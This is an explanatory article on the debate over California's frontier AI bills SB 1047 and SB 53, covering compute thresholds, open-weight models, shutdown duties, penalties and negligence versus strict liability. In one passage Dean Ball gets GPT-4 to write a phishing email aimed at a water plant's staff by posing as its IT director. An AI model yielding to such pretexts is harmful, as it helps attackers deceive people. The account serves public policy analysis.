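# How AI policy writers analysed Scott Wiener's frontier AI bills, SB 1047 and SB 53

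## What were SB 1047 and SB 53, and who wrote about them?

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote two California bills on the safety of the most powerful artificial intelligence models. SB 1047 passed the Legislature in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. Newsom signed SB 53, a narrower bill about publishing safety plans and reporting incidents, into law on 29 September 2025. Lawyers, policy analysts and newsletter writers argued over both bills, often clause by clause, and the text had often changed by the time someone replied.

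### The two bills

Wiener introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024. The bill aimed to prevent what it called critical harms: mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that did $500 million or more in damage, crimes of similar size by a model acting largely on its own, and other harms of comparable gravity. The text that reached Newsom, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), required the developer of a covered model (one large enough for the bill's duties to apply) to write a safety and security protocol before training and to publish it with redactions. The developer also had to test the model before releasing it, keep the ability to shut down the copies it controlled, report safety incidents within 72 hours and, from 2026, hire an outside auditor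 every year. It could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The bill also protected whistleblowers, made operators of large computing clusters check who their customers were, and planned a public cluster named CalCompute.

Three advocacy groups, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice, sponsored the bill. The California Chamber of Commerce and the trade associations TechNet and Chamber of Progress opposed it, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024). The bill still passed the Senate 32 to 1 on 21 May and the Assembly 48 to 16 on 28 August, and the Senate accepted the Assembly's changes 30 to 9 the next day, according to BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047*. Longterm Wiki's *SB 1047* summarises Newsom's objection. He argued that the bill sorted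 models by size and cost when the danger lay in how people deployed them, so it would cover large models in harmless settings but miss small ones in risky settings.

Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025. It requires large developers to publish a frontier AI framework, a document on how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, and to report serious safety incidents to the state. It also protects whistleblowers. SB 53 omits SB 1047's annual audits, shutdown requirement and general duty to take reasonable care. The law took effect on 1 January 2026.

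### The technical and legal terms

Both bills identify models by the amount of computing used to train them. Training sets a model's weights, the numerical parameters that turn an input into an output. The computing is usually measured in FLOP, the total number of single arithmetic operations. SB 1047's threshold was 10^26 FLOP. The bill's definition of a computing cluster started at a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second, and a cluster running at that speed would reach the threshold in about eleven and a half days. Real training runs take longer because no cluster sustains its theoretical maximum. FLOPS usually means operations per second, though some of the writing on the bill also uses it for the total.

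A developer can keep a model's weights on its own servers and sell access, or it can publish them. A model with published weights is called open-weight, though many writers use "open source" to mean much the same thing. Anyone can download, run and modify such a model. The most common modification is fine-tuning, or further training on new data, which can remove a model's safeguards. The February bill used the term "derivative models" for any copy of a model, modified or not, and any combination of a model with other software. Since nobody can recall weights once they are public, a law like this needs a rule about who is responsible for the copies.

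Under the negligence rule in California's Civil Code, people are responsible for injuries caused by their "want of ordinary care or skill". The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) listed this rule among the existing laws the bill would add to. Ordinary care, also called reasonable care, is the caution a prudent person would use in the circumstances. Suppose a developer runs every test a prudent developer would run, finds nothing, and releases a model that a criminal then uses in an attack no one could have foreseen. The developer would have a good defence under negligence law. Under strict liability, which courts apply to activities such as blasting, it would have to pay for the harm however careful it had been.

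A court can enforce such duties in several ways. Damages compensate the people harmed, while a civil penalty goes to the state. An injunction is an order to do something or to stop doing it. A court can issue one before any harm has happened, which is important for a bill about disasters.

Preemption is when federal law overrides state law. SB 1047 was one state's bill, but it affected an industry that sells everywhere, so whether Congress should act instead came up throughout the debate. The final text addressed preemption in a single sentence, which made the act inapplicable wherever federal law preempted it.

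### Three versions of SB 1047

The Legislature amended SB 1047 ten times between February and late August 2024. Three versions matter most for following the arguments: the one Wiener introduced, the one the Senate passed in May, and the one Newsom vetoed.

| | February 2024 | May 2024 | August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered models | Over 10^26 FLOP, or similar performance on benchmarks, or "similar general capability" | Over 10^26 FLOP, or enough computing to match a 2024 model of that size | Over 10^26 FLOP and over $100 million in computing cost; also fine-tuned versions of covered models that took at least 3×10^25 FLOP and over $10 million |
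| Standard of conduct | "Reasonably exclude" hazardous capabilities, or train and release under safeguards | The same test, now an optional "limited duty exemption" | Reasonable care to avoid unreasonable risk of critical harm |
| Penalties | Up to 10% of development cost without labour, 30% for repeat violations; a court could order deletion of the model | The same percentages of development cost; deletion still possible | Up to 10% of the cost of training computation, 30% for repeat violations, only after harm or imminent risk; injunctions and damages also available |
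| Regulator | Frontier Model Division in the Department of Technology | Frontier Model Division in the Department of Technology | No division; the Government Operations Agency issues regulations, which a nine-member Board of Frontier Models approves |

The Attorney General brought the lawsuits in every version.

The February version of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) required a developer to assess, before training a model, whether it could make a "positive safety determination". To make one, the developer had to reasonably exclude the possibility that the model had a hazardous capability or came close to one, with a margin for safety and an allowance for later modifications. A capability was hazardous if it could enable a critical harm in a way that would be significantly harder without a covered model. A developer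 that could make the determination certified it under penalty of perjury and was exempt from most of the remaining duties.

A developer that could not make the determination could still train the model if it secured the weights against theft, was able to shut the model down, followed outside safety guidance and wrote a protocol. It could not train the model if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. After training, it had to test the model and could try again to make the determination. If it still could not, it could release the model with safeguards, unless an unreasonable risk remained.

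A model could also count as safe solely because it would score below another model already considered safe. This provision remained in the spring texts, and *Thoughts on SB 1047*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, concluded that, in principle, only the organisations training the most powerful models would have to argue from scratch that their models were safe.

By the time the Senate voted, the determination had a new name and had become optional. Digital Policy Alert's *Passed Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* reports that, under the text of 21 May, developers "may determine" whether a model qualified for a limited duty exemption, but still had to "reasonably exclude" the hazard to get it. The California Legislature's amended *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) had already narrowed the performance test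 in April. A model under 10^26 FLOP now counted only if its developer had used enough computing to expect results like those of a 2024 model above that threshold. The April text also excused an honest mistake about a model's safety if the developer reported it within 30 days of the end of training and stopped running the model until it complied.

Wiener added the $100 million floor on 5 June, after the Senate had passed the bill and later than many accounts suggest. MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal* describes the amendments as a response to industry concerns. The California Legislature's June text of the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) prints the old wording beside the new. The amendments removed the performance test and replaced "reasonably exclude" with "provide reasonable assurance", with a note that this did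 not mean full or practical certainty. They also changed the penalties from a share of the cost of developing the model, excluding labour, to a share of the cost of the computing used to train it.

Later that month the Assembly's privacy committee proposed abolishing the limited duty exemption so that every covered model would have the same duties. It also proposed moving the Frontier Model Division into the Government Operations Agency under a new board. The August amendments removed the division and the perjury clause and settled on a reasonable care standard. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had asked for many of the August changes in a letter offering support if the Legislature amended the bill.

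The August text also moved a condition from injunctions to civil penalties. Under the February text, a court could grant an injunction only in response to harm or an imminent threat, but could impose a civil penalty without either. A claim that the state could punish a developer before anything had gone wrong is therefore fair to the February text but mostly wrong about the August one, at least for fines.

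### The writers

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter *Don't Worry About the Vase*, goes through bills section by section and says what he thinks each clause does. In *On the Proposed California SB 1047*, published in February 2024, he judged the bill a good-faith effort and helpful on balance, but worried that it had loopholes and too little enforcement power. He also disliked CalCompute and said he was generally against California acting as if it were the federal government. After the August amendments, he reread the whole text for *Guide to SB 1047* and called the bill "by far the best light-touch bill we are ever going to get".

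Dean Ball writes the newsletter *Hyperdimensional*. He was at the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University, when SB 1047 was introduced, then moved to the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, and later advised the White House on AI. His *California's Effort to Strangle AI* came out the week the bill was introduced and did much to shape the opposition's arguments. In it, Ball said that he analysed state and local policy for a living, that he was not a lawyer and might make legal mistakes, and that he admired Wiener's work on housing. Mowshowitz wrote his February post partly in reply, and concluded that either he or Ball had badly misread the bill.

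Some of the later disagreement between Ball and Mowshowitz arose because they were writing about different versions of the bill. In February, Ball objected that the bill could cover a model because of its performance alone, however little computing power it had used, and the version he was reading did allow that. Mowshowitz opened his August guide with the $100 million floor, which he presented as the one thing readers had to know.

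Ball and Mowshowitz also started from different views of the danger. Ball said he assumed that open-source AI was good for the world, for both safety and innovation, and called this assumption important to his piece but not decisive. He was sceptical of the warnings behind the bill, saying that safety advocates had said the same about OpenAI's earlier language models, GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4. Mowshowitz regretted that the bill's opening findings left out existential risk (threats to humanity's survival), and his main worry in February was that the drafters had not thought hard enough about models that dangerous. So Ball looked for burdens the bill would place on developers, especially those who publish their models' weights, while Mowshowitz looked for ways a dangerous model might escape its rules.

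*Lawfare*, an online publication on law and national security, ran pieces by both supporters and critics of the bills. Its writers on the subject included Gabriel Weil, Alan Rozenshtein, Kevin Frazier and Lam Tran. Weil is a law professor who works on liability for harm from AI, Rozenshtein taught law at the University of Minnesota while the Legislature was considering SB 1047, and Frazier is also a legal scholar. These three had the legal training that Ball had told his readers he lacked.

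## Which models would SB 1047 have covered, and could open models still be released?

The February text covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, as well as models that matched them on benchmarks (standard tests of ability) or had "similar general capability". Nobody was known to have trained a model with 10^26 FLOP, so Ball and Mowshowitz argued mostly about the other two criteria.

### The exchange of February 2024

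Ball agreed that only companies with billions to spend could use 10^26 FLOP. The benchmark route worried him more, because developers of open models compete on efficiency. GPT-3.5 had hundreds of billions of parameters when ChatGPT came out in 2022, and by early 2024 new open models were matching it almost every week with a small fraction as many. If this continued, a startup with a modest budget could build a covered model. He found the "general capability" route baffling, since the bill didn't define what a model had to be similar to.

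Ball also thought the developer of an open model could hardly rule out hazardous capabilities. Whether a phishing email leads to an attack on a water plant depends partly on how well the plant protects itself. He got GPT-4, a closed model that had gone through extensive safety testing, to write such an email by posing as a plant's IT director who needed staff to reset their passwords. Users of an open model could also switch off its safeguards. A developer that could not rule out the hazard could still release the model, but only if it prevented people from misusing the model or building a harmful derivative, which nobody can do once the weights are public. Ball concluded that the bill would "effectively outlaw all new open source AI models".

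Mowshowitz thought the definition covered only models as good as the best then available. He thought that at most GPT-4, Gemini Ultra and Claude qualified, and he was unsure about Claude. No open model came close. If any did later, he expected them to come from companies like Meta and Mistral rather than small startups. Most open models were also derivatives of other models, and the main duties applied only to non-derivative ones.

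In *A Rebuttal to Zvi Mowshowitz* (2024), Ball replied that he was worried about the coming years rather than current models. He expected open models to catch up with GPT-4 as they had with GPT-3.5. He also objected to grouping Mistral, a French startup less than a year old, with Meta and its 60,000 staff. He was willing to assume that derivatives were exempt, but argued that the exemption would be of little use if nobody could lawfully publish the foundation models they were built on. He admitted that he should have written "new open-source foundation models".

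Mowshowitz and Ball also disagreed about what a developer had to do before training. Mowshowitz called the safety determination an escape clause, because a developer that could not make that determination could still train the model, and he saw nothing in the bill that forbade training. Ball correctly pointed to the long list of duties that applied before training began, and the last item he had quoted in his first post forbade training while an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. But Mowshowitz was right that developers did not have to prove a model safe before training it.

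Much of the disagreement was about how to read a bill. Ball assumed that officials could enforce the text more or less to the letter. He pointed to nuclear power, where regulators do so, and to federal agencies that had spent two decades stretching old laws to gain authority. Courts might narrow a law, he thought, but only after litigation that a young company might not survive. Mowshowitz expected courts and officials to use common sense. If they enforced every law as written, he said, everyone would be in jail within the week. Ball answered that it would then matter who exercised that discretion, and he expected politics to influence those decisions as AI became more contentious.

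Neither Ball nor Mowshowitz applied his method consistently. Ball passed over the bill's very broad definition of artificial intelligence because he expected courts to narrow it, while Mowshowitz read the shutdown clause literally and complained that it was too weak. Ball's approach makes sense for a new law that courts have not yet interpreted, but it shows what the state could do with the text, which is not enough to support "outlaw", a claim about what would happen.

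### Training on top of someone else's model

The April version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) no longer contained the "similar general capability" route, but Ball still listed it in May in *California Senate Passes SB 1047* (2024). He conceded that the bill would not make any current model unlawful, but maintained that it would outlaw any future open model at or near the frontier.

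Mowshowitz answered the critics the same month, in question-and-answer form, in *Why Is Everyone Suddenly Furious About AI Regulation* (2024). He now estimated that the 10^26 threshold excluded every released model, including the three he had named in February. He also found a real flaw, which was that the bill exempted derivative models no matter how much further training they had received.

Suppose one company published a model trained with 2×10^26 FLOP, and another spent 10^27 FLOP training it further. The second company would have done most of the computing, but the first would remain responsible for the model. Mowshowitz proposed that a developer take over all the duties if its further training used more than 25% of the original training computation or 10^26 FLOP, whichever was lower. In this example the limit would be 5×10^25 FLOP, so the second company would be responsible.

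The Legislature's June text adopted the 25% rule without the 10^26 alternative. It also fixed a second problem that Mowshowitz had raised. The earlier test was whether a harm would be much harder to cause without any covered model, so even a harmless model might look dangerous because it made most work easier. The June text instead compared a model with what people could do without the models that had no safety exemption.

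Two weeks later the Assembly's privacy committee proposed replacing the 25% rule with a fixed 3×10^25 FLOP, and the August amendments added the $10 million minimum. The two rules set the same threshold for an original model of 1.2×10^26 FLOP. For a model of 10^27 FLOP, the percentage rule would have kept its developer responsible until someone added 2.5×10^26 FLOP, more than eight times the fixed limit. The change helped anyone publishing a very large open model.

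The Legislature's final text appears to contain a drafting mistake. It counts a fine-tuned copy as a derivative only if the fine-tuning used no more than 3×10^25 FLOP but cost *more* than $10 million. Under a literal reading, a copy whose safeguards someone had removed for a few thousand dollars was neither a covered model nor a derivative. Mowshowitz assumed the opposite in his August guide, where he treated the original developer as responsible for every fine-tune costing less than $10 million. The legal blog Inside Global Tech described fine-tuned derivatives as needing at least 3×10^25 FLOP and more than $10 million, which was the bill's test for a new covered model.

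A court would probably have agreed with Mowshowitz, since the act called for a liberal interpretation that served its purposes. But enforcing the bill to the letter would have freed open developers from one of the duties they most feared.

### Shutting down a model that anyone can copy

Many critics thought that the shutdown duty alone made open models illegal, because no developer can switch off copies on other people's computers. The April text defined a full shutdown as stopping the model on all machines "within custody, control, or possession of a person". Mowshowitz took this to mean the developer's own machines. The drafters would have had little reason to mention custody if they had meant every copy, but "a person" could mean anyone. The June text replaced "a person" with the developer and the operator of a computing cluster, and exempted models offered under a licence that anyone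 could accept without negotiating. The final text limited the duty to training and to models and derivatives "controlled by a developer".

Unlike the critics, Mowshowitz thought the clause favoured open models, because it gave them a special exemption from an important safety rule. He considered the exemption dangerous, since an emergency might require shutting down every copy of a model.

The harder problem for open developers was the ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, because the August text also counted the risk from derivatives. Anyone publishing weights would therefore have had to test the model on the assumption that users would remove its safeguards. But the final text excluded harms from information that an ordinary person could find elsewhere, and harms to which the model did not materially contribute.

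An open model that passed such tests could be released, and one that failed might still be released in closed form, with safeguards the developer controlled. Mowshowitz accepted that this could hold back open models in particular, but said that would be because they were more dangerous. Ball saw the same outcome as a drawback because of his starting assumption about open models, and better drafting could not have settled that disagreement.

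### What the thresholds meant in money

Under the August version of the bill, a newly trained model would have been covered only if its training used more than 10^26 FLOP and cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. The Government Operations Agency would have updated the FLOP thresholds every year, starting by January 2027. Only the Legislature could have changed the dollar amounts, apart from automatic inflation adjustments. Few people seem to have understood this. Mowshowitz heard of an informal survey in which only about a quarter of people were confident that the $100 million threshold could not be lowered.

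The price of computing determined which of the two tests mattered. Developers train large models on GPUs, chips that do many calculations at once. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta reported that each of its Nvidia H100 GPUs sustained roughly 400 trillion operations per second while training its largest model. That is about 1.4×10^18 FLOP an hour, so 10^26 FLOP would take roughly 70 million GPU-hours. In its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the Chinese company DeepSeek assumed a rental price of $2 an hour for a similar chip. At that price, the run would cost about $140 million. The law firm Akin Gump also put the cost of reaching the threshold at over $100 million in *California Introduces Senate Bill 1047* (2024).

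At a compute price of $2 an hour, $100 million would buy only about 7×10^25 FLOP, which is below the bill's FLOP threshold. Any model that passed the FLOP test would therefore also pass the dollar test, so the FLOP test decided which models the bill covered. If the price fell below about $1.43 an hour, the dollar test would decide instead, because a model could pass the FLOP test for less than $100 million.

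Fine-tuning a model with 3×10^25 FLOP takes about 21 million GPU-hours. At the same price of $2 per GPU-hour, that costs $42 million, more than four times the $10 million minimum. The price would have to fall below about 48 cents before the dollar minimum, rather than the compute threshold, determined whether a fine-tuned model was covered.

| Price per GPU-hour | Cost of 10^26 FLOP | Test that decides coverage | Cost of 3×10^25 FLOP | Test that decides coverage |
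|---|---|---|---|---|
| $4.00 | $280 million | FLOP | $84 million | FLOP |
| $2.00 | $140 million | FLOP | $42 million | FLOP |
| $1.00 | $70 million | Dollars | $21 million | FLOP |
| $0.40 | $28 million | Dollars | $8.4 million | Dollars |

Mowshowitz expected the dollar tests to decide both cases. He was "very confident" that 10^26 FLOP would cost less than $100 million by January 2027, and presumed that 3×10^25 FLOP would cost less than $10 million. From a rental price of $2 an hour, the cost of computing would have to fall by about 30% for the first prediction to hold, through cheaper rental or faster chips. That seems quite likely over two and a half years. The second prediction would require a fall of about 76%, which is a lot to expect in that time.

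He also argued that the agency could in effect only raise its FLOP thresholds, because the dollar minimums would make lowering them pointless. That is true only when the dollar minimums determine which models are covered. At $2 an hour, halving the 10^26 threshold would have brought in models between 7×10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, which would have met the $100 million minimum. The final text required the agency to keep the thresholds in line with technical developments, without specifying whether to raise or lower them. Ball had warned in May that the regulator might expand its own reach, and his concern still partly applied to the FLOP thresholds after the August amendments. The $100 million minimum would still have excluded nearly all startups.

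### Does computing power pick out the dangerous models?

Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, argued against such thresholds in general in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argued that the relationship between computing power and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Better data and training methods let small new models beat much larger old ones, and a developer can improve a model's answers by using more computing power when the model runs, which a training threshold does not count. She also doubted that anyone could predict which abilities would appear at which scale. She concluded that the thresholds then in use would probably fail to reduce risk.

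A law could instead test a model's capability, as SB 1047 partly did until June. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, objected that this was anticompetitive, because a company that matched the leaders with a smaller model would still face the same compliance costs. Mowshowitz replied that the purpose was to make capable models safe, and that 10^26 FLOP was only the best available approximation of "capable". When Wiener replaced the performance test with the $100 million minimum, Mowshowitz wrote in *SB 1047 Is Weakened* (2024) that the change "severely weakens" the bill.

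By August he was defending the new version. He argued that benchmarks might not measure the relevant danger and that a developer could easily make a model fail one on purpose. He said critics had "rightfully lambasted" an early version for relying on capabilities, though in February he had liked the clause that extended coverage to models with similar performance. His main answer to objections like Hooker's was that computing power only determined which models to test. Once a model exceeded the thresholds, its developer had to look for dangerous capabilities, and if it found none, it could proceed with ordinary precautions.

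This works only if the dangerous models are above the thresholds, and cheap, strong models soon put that in doubt. In December 2024, DeepSeek published the weights of DeepSeek-V3, which uses 37 billion parameters for each token (a word or part of a word) and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, training took about 3.3×10^24 FLOP, a thirtieth of SB 1047's compute threshold. DeepSeek estimated that the training run cost $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments. In January 2025 it published R1, a reasoning model built on V3, which performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 on several mathematics and coding benchmarks.

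So Ball was right that efficient open models would catch up, and they did so sooner than Mowshowitz's February post suggested. The first text would probably have covered R1 on Mowshowitz's reading, under which a model counted if it was as good as the best available. V3 was far below both thresholds in the August text, which would have covered R1 only if the further training had been enormous. The June amendments had answered Ball's objection by making it much easier for capable models to fall outside the bill as training became more efficient. In his August guide, Mowshowitz had already listed the worry that falling prices and better algorithms would leave the thresholds too high, but replied that it was still a good bill.

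The gap between open and closed models has stayed small. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated from the testing firm Artificial Analysis's benchmark scores that the best open-weight model on 3 December 2026, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. Benchmark scores are only a rough guide to whether a model could help cause a critical harm. But if dangerous capabilities spread at a similar speed, the tests SB 1047 required of the largest developers would have given the public a few months' warning before an open model caught up. The bill would have placed no duty on that model's developer unless the model's own training run had passed both thresholds.

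## What would developers have been liable for, and who would have enforced it?

Under the February text, whoever certified that a covered model was safe did so under penalty of perjury. Ball took this to mean that anyone who signed a certificate that turned out to be wrong would be guilty of a felony, even if they had no part in the harm. In his reply to Mowshowitz, he said the signer risked four years in jail. In *Dean Ball on the new California AI bill* (2024), which the blog Marginal Revolution posted in April, he described the certificate as a guarantee that the model had no hazardous capability.

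Mowshowitz answered in May that perjury means knowingly lying, that many ordinary government forms carry the same penalty, and that federal prosecutors bring only 300 to 400 perjury cases a year. The federal figure is weak evidence because California prosecutors would have handled these cases. But he was right about what perjury means. A developer had to certify that it could "reasonably exclude" a hazardous capability, and it would not have committed perjury if it honestly believed this but was wrong.

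Ball himself asked how an uncertain claim about the future could be knowingly false, but said he would still read the bill as written. Perjury law, as written, requires a knowing falsehood, so a literal reading supports Mowshowitz. In September, Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) listed the meaning of perjury among the things opponents had misrepresented. By then the August amendments had removed the clause, and the final bill contained no criminal penalties for developers.

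### What the August text did

On a *Lawfare* podcast with Rozenshtein and Frazier, *Gavin Newsom Vetos a Controversial AI Safety Bill* (2024), Ball said the main complaint in Anthropic's letter was that a developer could face significant liability for a minor breach of the bill's procedures even if its model had harmed no one. Anthropic wanted the law to focus on actual harm. It also thought the whistleblower rules were too broad, since they covered janitors and cafeteria staff, and it asked the Legislature to drop the Frontier Model Division. The amendments at least partly addressed all three concerns.

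The amended bill required a developer to take reasonable care to keep its covered models, and their derivatives, from posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm. If the Attorney General sued, the court would consider four things in deciding whether the developer had taken that care:

- the quality of its safety and security protocol
- how faithfully it had followed the protocol
- how the protocol compared with those of developers of similarly powerful models
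- how rigorously it had investigated, documented and managed the risk of critical harm

The text called these considerations "relevant but not conclusive", so a good protocol would have helped a developer in court without guaranteeing a win.

A harm counted as critical only if the model had caused or "materially enabled" it through something the developer did, such as releasing the model. Mowshowitz took "materially" to mean a significant contribution that changed the outcome. Ball said on the podcast that nobody knew what the phrase meant. A model that wrote working code for an attack on a power grid would clearly have qualified, and one that only edited the attackers' emails would not. A court would have had to decide harder cases, such as a model that saved months of work for attackers who might have managed without it.

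The Attorney General could ask for an injunction before any harm occurred, for example to make a developer run a test it had skipped. A fine required a violation that caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or created an imminent risk to public safety. Mowshowitz wrote that fines would follow critical harms, but the clause he quoted was broader, because it set no $500 million minimum for the damage. He was right that most violations would no longer lead to a fine before something went wrong, which he called "rather scary" for a law about catastrophes.

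Suppose a developer spends $150 million on computing to train a model, skips a test that its protocol promised, and releases the model. Attackers then follow the model's instructions to do $600 million of damage to a power grid. The civil penalty could be at most 10% of the training cost, or $15 million, for a first violation and 30%, or $45 million, for a later one. Damages, potentially $600 million, would be added to the penalty, and the court could also award punitive damages. If the state had discovered the skipped test before release, it could have sought an injunction but probably not a fine.

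The victims could also have sued on their own, because the bill left other laws in force.

### How much the bill added to negligence law

On the podcast, Rozenshtein summed up the final bill as a kind of statutory negligence for advanced AI, which the state could enforce even without a specific harm. Frazier and Ball broadly agreed. Mowshowitz thought the negligence part was nothing new, since a company whose carelessness causes a disaster can already expect to be sued and will probably lose. In his view, the bill mainly added disclosure. Developers would have to publish their safety plans and test results, so outsiders could point out weaknesses while there was still time to fix them.

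He then used this point against the critics. He argued that if breaching the duty already made a developer liable, a law that repeated the duty could not threaten the industry, because a company's plans were either already unlawful or would stay lawful.

That is a good answer to anyone who called the bill a ban, but it doesn't show that the bill would have changed little for developers. Negligence law normally lets people sue for damages only after they have been harmed. SB 1047 would have let the Attorney General go to court earlier, and a duty matters more when someone is likely to enforce it. The published plans and audits would also have given victims evidence that is otherwise hard to obtain. Mowshowitz listed several of these changes as advantages of the bill. If the changes had made developers more careful, they would also have made some projects more expensive or riskier for the companies.

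The reach of existing law was also uncertain. Software companies have mostly escaped negligence claims, partly because lawyers have struggled to say what a careful software developer would do. A statute that named the duty and listed the relevant evidence would have made it harder for developers to escape claims on that ground. Mowshowitz had suggested in May that the bill might instead protect developers, who could point to their compliance when victims sued. Under the August text, developers could have offered their compliance as evidence, but a court could still have found them negligent.

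### Would reasonable care have become strict liability?

Ball (2024), in *SB 1047 is Amended*, feared that the result would be "in essence, strict liability" for frontier developers, especially those that published their weights. There were no settled standards for testing such models, and users could trick nearly all of them into giving harmful instructions. He had read Anthropic's letter as proposing that liability should depend largely on the safety plan, so that a developer would be liable if its plan was weaker than its competitors', though he acknowledged that others disputed this reading. The final bill made the plan only one of several considerations, so he expected courts and juries to decide the rest, with guidance from the state.

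On paper, reasonable care and strict liability differ greatly. If the developer in the power-grid example had run every sensible test, it would probably have owed nothing under the August text and $600 million under strict liability. Ball's fear was about how juries would apply the standard after a catastrophe. Jurors would know the attack had succeeded, so a test nobody had thought of beforehand might look obvious to them. His worry is reasonable, but it applies to every negligence case, including those that victims could already bring. The bill would have added to it mainly by making lawsuits easier to bring and win.

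Ball had a better case about open models. Once people have downloaded Meta's weights, Meta cannot see what they ask the model or cut off a dangerous user, as OpenAI can with ChatGPT. In court, Meta would therefore have had to defend its decision to publish the weights at all.

He seems to have worried less about the standard after the veto. On the podcast he said it was still hard to know what reasonable care meant for frontier models, but comparing safety plans helped clarify it. He also called publishing the plans a good idea for the industry.

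In his best-known comparison, made in August, Ball asked readers to imagine a law from 1984, the year Apple launched the Macintosh, that made computer manufacturers legally responsible for any major harm people did with their machines. Such a law would probably have damaged the industry, but the August version of SB 1047 was much narrower. Under its rules, Apple would have been liable only if it had carelessly created an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or damage on a similar scale, and if the Macintosh had contributed materially to the harm. It is hard to think of a case from the 1980s that would have met both conditions.

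The comparison worked better in February, when Ball asked whether Apple could guarantee that nobody would use a MacBook to cause substantial harm. The bill then still judged how hazardous a model was by comparing it with having no covered models at all. A computer would count as hazardous by that test, because every large cyberattack needs one. When Ball made a version of the comparison in August, he did not account for the narrower test adopted in June.

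Ball also conceded that if models were about to become as dangerous as the bill's supporters expected, the amended bill would be among the lightest ways to respond. He didn't think anyone had shown that this was about to happen, and he wanted lawmakers to react to known facts. Mowshowitz expected waiting for a disaster to produce a much harsher law, written in a hurry. Their disagreement about liability therefore depended largely on how much evidence of danger a legislature should require before it acts.

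### Weil's case for strict liability

Weil (2024), in *The Pros and Cons of California's Proposed SB-1047 AI Safety Law*, supported the spring version of the bill but thought it required too little of developers. He argued that because nobody knew how to make frontier models reliably safe, a developer could take every recognised precaution and still cause a catastrophe. The state would then struggle to prove a violation, because no better precaution was known at the time. Weil wanted developers to be liable for the harm however careful they had been, so that they would have a reason to look for new safety methods instead of only following established ones.

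In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), an interview on an AI safety podcast, Weil gave the example of drivers. If they must pay for the injuries they cause, they will drive carefully and also skip trips they don't need. Negligence law does less to discourage unnecessary trips, since liability depends mainly on how well someone drove. For an AI company, the equivalent of deciding whether to take a trip is deciding whether to train or release a model at all.

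Weil based the proposal on the existing rule for abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, applies strict liability where an activity is uncommon and carries a highly significant, foreseeable risk even when everyone involved takes reasonable care. Training a model with more than 10^26 FLOP was uncommon in 2024, but the risk is harder to establish. Weil argued that a model met the test if it could plausibly do $500 million of damage and nobody knew how to make it safe. But a plausible harm may still be very unlikely, and a court would want evidence of how likely it was.

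He answered the objection about innovation by saying that strict liability only makes developers pay for the harm they cause, so a model that does more good than harm should still be profitable. That is true only if the developer collects most of the benefit. Suppose a model brings society $10 billion in benefits, causes $3 billion in harm and earns its developer $2 billion. Society gains $7 billion, but under strict liability the developer would lose $1 billion, so it would not release the model. The problem is worst for open models, whose developers give away most of the benefit. Ramakrishnan, a professor at Yale Law School, argues that negligence suits AI models better, partly because it gives more weight to the benefits a risky activity brings to others.

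Strict liability also fails when the harm exceeds what the company can pay. A company worth $10 billion might have a model with a one in a thousand chance of doing $1 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $1 billion, but a court can collect at most $10 billion from the company, so the company's expected cost is only $10 million, a hundredth of the expected harm.

Weil recognised this problem and proposed punitive damages for smaller accidents that could have been much worse. If the imaginary model also had a one in five chance of such an accident, punitive damages of about $5 billion would bring the company's expected cost close to the full $1 billion. He also wanted developers of hazardous models to carry insurance, so that more money would be available to victims and an insurer would have a say in risky releases. Both ideas require someone to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that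 has never happened, and a small error could change the damages by billions.

He made a related criticism of the bill's fines, which depended on what a model cost to train and not on how dangerous it was. The August text kept this feature. A developer that spent $1.5 billion on computing could have been fined up to $150 million for a first violation, while the developer in the earlier example could have been fined up to $15 million for the same attack.

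### Ball's study of liability

In February 2025 Ball published a two-part study that he said grew out of the confusion about liability in the SB 1047 debate, "my own included". *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part I)* (2025) is mostly history. Americans had long used contracts to divide the risk of accidents. In the mid-twentieth century, judges and scholars extended strict liability to manufactured products, hoping that companies would compete to make them safer. Ball judged the change a failure and blamed it for expensive lawsuits, vaccine makers leaving the American market, and medical malpractice premiums that rose 30% a year in the late 1970s and early 1980s. He thought that if AI needed a liability rule, negligence might be better than strict liability.

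The history is a useful warning about Weil's proposal, but it proves less than Ball suggested. Ball admitted that the evidence on lives saved was mixed, which makes it hard to judge whether the benefits outweighed the harms. He also had to correct his claim that manufacturers were strictly liable for design defects, because American law had moved towards a test more like negligence in 1998.

*How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* (2025) concluded that tort law, the law of civil wrongs such as negligence, very likely already applied to AI. Contracts in which users gave up the right to sue were software companies' main protection, but courts had begun to allow some claims anyway. Ball cited a case against Snap over a filter that displayed a user's speed and had led to car crashes. He described defending the status quo as the riskiest choice for the industry, because judges could extend strict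 liability to AI without any legislature voting on it.

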